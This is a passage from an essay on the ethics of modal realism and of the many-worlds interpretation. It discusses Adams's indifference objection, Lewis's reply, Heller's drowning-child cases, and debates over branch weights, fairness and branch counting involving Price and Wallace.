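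On Lewis's view, nobody lives in more than one world, but people have counterparts in other worlds who resemble them closely and are different people. If you might have been a plumber, a counterpart of yours in another world is a plumber. Lewis also thought that the word "actual" works like the word "here", so each speaker uses it to refer to her own world. If being actual were a special property that only one world had, you could never know that your world had it, because counterparts with the same evidence would believe that their worlds had it and be wrong.

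Lewis argued that all these universes are useful because they let philosophers define possibility, necessity and much else in simpler terms. He thought this was a reason, though not a decisive one, to believe in them.

### The indifference objection

In *Theories of Actuality* (1974), Adams responds to an earlier paper in which Lewis compared "actual" to "here". On that account, Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz differ in actuality only in how they are related to us. Adams thinks this conflicts with our values. A fictional character's sorrows may move us, but we don't believe it is bad that evils occur in a merely possible world, though it would be bad if they were actual. He asks what is wrong with making an evil actual if it will happen in some other world anyway, and doubts that Lewis can give an ethically satisfying answer.

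Adams says little more about it than that, but other philosophers have developed his question into an argument.

1. If modal realism is true, every evil that could happen does happen in some world.
2. Which worlds exist, and what they contain, could not have been otherwise, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choices.
3. So preventing an evil in this world doesn't change the total amount of good or evil across all the worlds.
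4. If an act doesn't change the total, there is no reason to do it.

As Miller summarises the argument, modal realism leads to moral indifference. Since we obviously have reason to prevent evils, the critics infer that modal realism is false.

In an infinite universe, saving a drowning child at least adds a life to a total that was already infinite. Under modal realism it adds nothing, because a world in which the child lives and a world in which the child drowns both exist whatever you do. Comparing the options place by place doesn't help, because no place differs between them.

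### "They aren't your evils"

Lewis replies in a section called "A Road to Indifference?". Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, explains that Lewis considers a version of the argument about self-interest as well as the one about morality. In the self-interest version, there is no point in trying to get what you want, because a counterpart will get it if you don't. Cresswell compares this to a lottery. Someone who buys a ticket knows that somebody else will win if she doesn't, but she wants to win it herself. Lewis thinks our moral aims are like this too, and writes that evils in other worlds "aren't your evils."

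Lewis calls these aims egocentric, a word that sounds more selfish than he means. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, points out that it would cover concern for one's family, one's country, or the planet and all its inhabitants. Lewis thought of morality in terms of virtue, honour, loyalty and affection. A person with those values asks how she should act and what she owes to the people around her, without considering the sum of good across all worlds. The argument troubles only those who want to maximise the good wherever it occurs, and Lewis had little sympathy for them. He wrote that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough" and that it was probably too universalistic already.

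This works well for promises and personal ties. A father has a reason to save his own daughter that he doesn't have to save his counterpart's daughter. It works less well for strangers. Cresswell is reminded of people who respond to talk of poverty abroad by saying that we are responsible for our own, which is a substantive moral view that others reject. Lewis has to count a stranger on the far side of this universe as one of our own, but not a stranger in another universe, though we share only a space with the first and have no more affection for them than for the second.

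### Roz and Lisa

Mark Heller defended the indifference objection in a 2003 paper, using cases that Cresswell quotes. In the first, a child called Righty is drowning, and only Roz can row out and save her. Roz obviously must save her, and Heller says any metaphysical theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

In the second, another child, Lefty, is drowning on a distant planet, where only Lisa can save her. Roz and Lisa start out in identical brain states. Each will save the child in front of her if a certain electron in her brain ends up spin-up, and won't if it ends up spin-down. A law of nature ensures that the two electrons always end up in opposite states, so exactly one child will be saved, whatever Roz chooses. Heller thinks Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty. He argues that modal realism would put all of us in her position, since whenever one of us saves a child, a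 counterpart lets one drown.

This is the reverse of the case of Ada and Ben, whose choices tended to match. The table shows how many children survive.

| | Lisa saves Lefty | Lisa doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Roz saves Righty | 2 | 1 |
| Roz doesn't | 1 | 0 |

On the evidential theory, only the top right and bottom left cells matter, because Roz knows that Lisa will do the opposite of what Roz does, so each of Roz's options is worth one life. On the causal theory, Roz takes Lisa's choice as fixed. Saving Righty means one more survivor in either column, so Roz should start rowing.

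A commenter on a blog post by the philosopher Alexander Pruss uses this similarity to defend Lewis. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Lewis would, already holds that an agent should ignore correlations between her choice and things it doesn't cause. The commenter argues that she should therefore ignore the correlation with her counterpart's choice too, and save the child.

Pruss isn't convinced, because the analogy requires a predictor who can't be wrong. He thinks people could choose freely in front of such a predictor only if something like backwards causation were at work, and in that case they should take one box. The commenter replies that Lewis believed free choice was compatible with determinism, so this would be an objection to a different part of Lewis's philosophy.

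The defence's claim that saving the child adds a survivor raises a more awkward problem. The claim requires holding the other worlds fixed and imagining the whole collection with one more rescue, but Lewis thought the collection could not have been different. Cresswell quotes him as saying it is "futile to want the entire system of worlds to satisfy a condition". A causal theorist could allow reasoning about impossible situations, as one proposed repair for determinism does, but would then have to explain which ones are relevant.

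### Another world or another place?

Cresswell thinks Heller has misunderstood modal realism. Cresswell starts from a simple account of obligation, on which you should do something if some world open to you in which you do it is better than every open world in which you don't. This account ranks worlds individually and never adds their values together. It gives the same answers whether the worlds are concrete or abstract.

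He also points out that for Lewis, "this happens in another world" just means "this is possible". So "if I don't save the child, my counterpart will" means only "if I don't save the child, I still could have". That possibility makes you blameworthy rather than excusing you, because if no counterpart saved the child, you couldn't have saved the child either.

The reply depends on treating Lewis's worlds as possibilities rather than as additional places. Cresswell agrees with most of what Heller says about additional places. He thinks that if somebody in a disconnected part of the actual world always did the good we failed to do, that could affect our obligations. He denies only that modal realism implies anything like this.

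It is hard to see how Lewis can maintain this distinction, since he believed the people in his worlds are flesh and blood and suffer as we do. *Dorr on modal realism* (2010), a blog post about a paper by Cian Dorr, argues that modal realism would be better without the distinction. There seems to be no principled reason why a boundary in space and time should also be the boundary of what is actual. Dorr's modal realist accepts all of Lewis's universes but says they are all actual. They would then be like galaxies that nobody can reach, and Cresswell's defence would no longer apply.

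Comparing single worlds instead of the whole collection does prevent indifference, but an agent can't justify this restriction by saying that the other worlds are isolated from her. The isolation argument lets her leave something out because including it would not change which option is best. Including the other worlds would change that, because saving the child is better than walking past if she assesses only her own world, but the two are equally good if she assesses all the worlds together. She needs another reason for the restriction, such as Lewis's appeal to loyalty or a view of morality on which each person is responsible for her own conduct. A utilitarian who thinks that everyone's suffering matters equally can't use either reason without giving up some of her utilitarianism.

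One could also defend Lewis by distinguishing two things a moral judgement might mean. "There's no milk" is true when someone says it in front of an empty fridge, even though the shops are full of milk. Similarly, "it would be wrong to let the child drown" might be true when we ignore other worlds, as we nearly always do, and false when we take them into account. This makes ordinary moral judgements correct in the sense people intend, but it doesn't explain why someone who knows about the other worlds should go on ignoring them.

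Even if all these defences failed, it wouldn't follow that modal realism is false. *The Normative Irrelevance of the Actual* (2009), from the same blog as the post on Dorr, argues that our moral beliefs are conditional on the facts. We think it is fine to wear mismatched socks because we assume it harms nobody. If an oracle told us that it caused a kitten agonising pain every time, we would change our minds. Similarly, we can't infer that Suzy wouldn't have used the truth to hurt people from the belief that John was wrong to lie to her. Heller's argument has the same form, since it starts from what Roz ought to do and draws a conclusion about which universes exist.

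### How branches form

In quantum mechanics, a particle such as an electron can be in a superposition, or combination, of states, for example spin up and spin down. When a physicist measures the spin, she always finds one or the other. The textbook explanation is that measurement collapses the superposition into a single state. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) describes the many-worlds interpretation, in which the superposition doesn't collapse. It spreads to everything the electron interacts with, until one version of the physicist has seen "up" and another has seen "down".

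These two physicists never notice each other because of a process called decoherence. The parts of a superposition can interfere, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others, as overlapping ripples on a pond do. Physicists detect superpositions by looking for this interference. It happens only if the parts come back together with nothing else in the world differing between them. This is possible for a single well-shielded electron but not for the pointer on a measuring device, because air molecules and light bounce off the pointer differently depending on where it points, and then go on to disturb other things. Almost at once, the two parts of the superposition differ in the states of an enormous number of particles. To bring them back together, someone would have to undo every one of these changes.

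From then on, each part develops as if the other weren't there. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, David Wallace describes the result as a branching system of approximately classical regions. Decoherence makes interference between the branches extremely small but never exactly zero, so they are only approximately isolated, and there is no precise moment when they split.

Each branch has a weight, which is the square of the size of its part of the superposition, and the weights add up to 1. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the weight of a result is the probability of getting it. This is called the Born rule. If ordinary quantum mechanics gives a 30% chance of "up" and a 70% chance of "down", then in the many-worlds interpretation there is an "up" branch with weight 0.3 and a "down" branch with weight 0.7.

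Researchers still disagree about why the weights should act as probabilities when every result occurs. Hugh Everett, who proposed the interpretation in 1957, proved that over a long series of measurements, the branches whose results depart far from the Born rule have a total weight close to 0. But as *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) points out, this makes those branches negligible only if a low weight already means a low probability.

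### Past branches and future branches

Suppose a physicist measured a particle's spin yesterday and saw "up". The branch where the result was "down" is now causally isolated from her, apart from negligible interference. The isolation argument therefore applies to that branch as it does to a distant galaxy.

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to give a patient a drug whose action depends on a quantum event. If she gives it, he will recover in branches with a total weight of 0.9 and die in the rest. These branches have not split yet, and their weights depend on what she does. They are effects of her choice, so the isolation argument gives her no reason to ignore any of them. After the split, each of her successors will see one result and be unable to observe the other, just as the people who launched the ship cannot observe the colony.

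Pruss thinks branching, like modal realism, destroys the part of ethics that deals with consequences. He says that the whole of reality is the same whatever we do, and that preventing an evil only changes which branch we are in.

Pruss seems to overlook the weights of quantum branches. Lewis's worlds have no weights, and the collection of worlds could not have been different. In the many-worlds interpretation, the weight of the branches where a child drowns depends partly on people's characters and decisions. If Roz is firmly resolved to help, she rows out to the child in branches with nearly all the weight, though in a minute fraction a freak event in her brain stops her. If she were callous, she would walk past in branches with nearly all the weight. Pruss could reply that the laws and the initial state of the universe fix all the weights in advance. But that is a worry about determinism,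 and it would be just as serious if there were only one branch.

*Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) similarly proposes multiplying the value of each outcome by its measure, or weight, and adding up the results. The paper argues against the view that many-worlds makes deadly risks harmless because some successor always survives. A risk that leaves a person alive only in branches with a total weight of 0.001 destroys 99.9% of that person's future.

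### Price on fairness between successors

For a doctor who believes in only one future, giving a patient a drug may risk death. If she accepts many-worlds, she is certain that the patient will die in some branches and recover in others. On an approach developed by Hilary Greaves, she has nothing to be uncertain about, so a branch's weight measures how much she should care about what happens in it.

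In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), Huw Price argues that this turns every choice into a decision about the welfare of a group, made up of the agent's future descendants in all the branches and anyone else she cares about. People don't usually think the right way to treat a group is to maximise a sum of its members' welfare. Most would refuse to kill an unwilling organ donor, even to save several others. Price quotes the principle that nobody should knowingly gain pleasure for some people at the cost of pain for another.

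For example, suppose an agent can either give all her successors welfare 10, or give successors with a total weight of 0.9 welfare 20 and the others −50. The weighted sum for the second option is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13, so an agent who maximises it will choose that option. This might be a reasonable gamble if she had a single future, but with many branches some of her successors will certainly be miserable so that the others can be better off, and Price thinks she may reasonably object. His way of thinking can also favour risk. He suggests that someone who believes in many worlds might be inclined to play lotteries, presumably because a ticket costs each successor very little and makes at least one of them rich.

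Wallace gives two replies in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). The first is that an agent can get most of what Price wants by changing her utilities. If learning about branching convinces her that misery is worse than she thought, she can count it as −150 instead of −50. The second option is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3, and she will refuse it while still maximising a weighted sum.

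The second reply is to someone who would not accept any suffering, however low the weight of the branch where it happens. Suppose she prefers reward r₁ to reward r₂, and p is a terrible punishment. She would choose r₂ over a mixture that gives r₁ with weight 1 − w and p with weight w, no matter how small w is. This violates Wallace's Continuity axiom, which requires her to prefer the mixture once w is small enough.

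She could reject the axiom, but she would have trouble living by her rule. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) explains that, besides its ordinary results, an act can have a great many branches of extremely low weight in which bizarre things happen, such as a smartphone turning into a simulacrum of a salamander. Some of these branches will contain terrible suffering even if she spends the day in bed, so her rule would forbid everything. The paper concludes that people rolling a quantum die can leave such futures out because their weights are so low, but it adds that the actual existence of such futures may not be morally harmless.

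Wallace's first reply is also limited. By changing her utilities, an agent can give priority to her worst-off successors, but she can't express an objection to inequality between them, because inequality is a relation between branches and utilities are assigned to each branch separately. An agent who cared about this kind of inequality wherever it occurred couldn't ignore branches that had already split off, just as some egalitarians can't ignore people in an isolated galaxy. Price's agent can still ignore those branches if she cares only about inequality among the branches that will descend from her choice.

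### Does the number of branches matter?

Wallace also argues that a rational agent is indifferent to branching as such. She should not care whether a process splits the world if the split doesn't change what any of her successors gets. This is a substantial claim, because an agent who counted branches would disagree.

A quantum bet pays 10 if the result is "up" and nothing if it is "down", and each result has a weight of ½. If the result is "down", a quantum device then displays one of 99 numbers. On a simple count, there is one branch with a payout and 99 without. If the agent cares about each branch equally, the bet is worth 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, and she would rather have 1 for certain. If she values each branch in proportion to its weight, the bet is worth 5, with or without the display.

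The difference is even greater for an altruist. If every branch counted as a full population, each split would double the number of happy people, and causing as many splits as possible might be the best thing anyone could do. If branches count in proportion to their weight, a split that changes nobody's welfare leaves the total unchanged.

Wallace gives two arguments for his view in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*. The first is that if the agent can think of herself as uncertain which successor she will be, more splitting makes no difference to what she should expect. He accepts that this won't persuade people who reject that way of thinking. The second is that nobody could follow a policy of counting branches. An agent who tried would have to track microscopic events, such as the decay of single atoms, and calculate how much branching each of her options would cause over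 the lifetime of the universe.

*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that an agent might roughly follow a policy that depends on the number of branches, for instance by choosing acts that produce entropy faster. In any case, a policy can be hard to follow and still have the right aim. The paper takes the heart of Wallace's case to be a third argument, that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Decoherence is gradual and approximate, so the count depends on how finely one chooses to divide things up.

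This seems the best of the three, since an agent can hardly maximise a quantity that doesn't exist. But it doesn't show that she should care about branches in proportion to their weight. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) notes that a defender of branch-counting could contest several axioms Wallace uses to derive the Born rule. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Greaves suggests that an earlier version of the derivation may show only that caring by weight is coherent, not that every rational agent must do so.

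An agent can consistently accept Wallace's view about branching but reject his view about fairness. She could treat the display of 99 numbers as irrelevant and still refuse to make a tenth of her future branches, by weight, miserable for the benefit of the rest.
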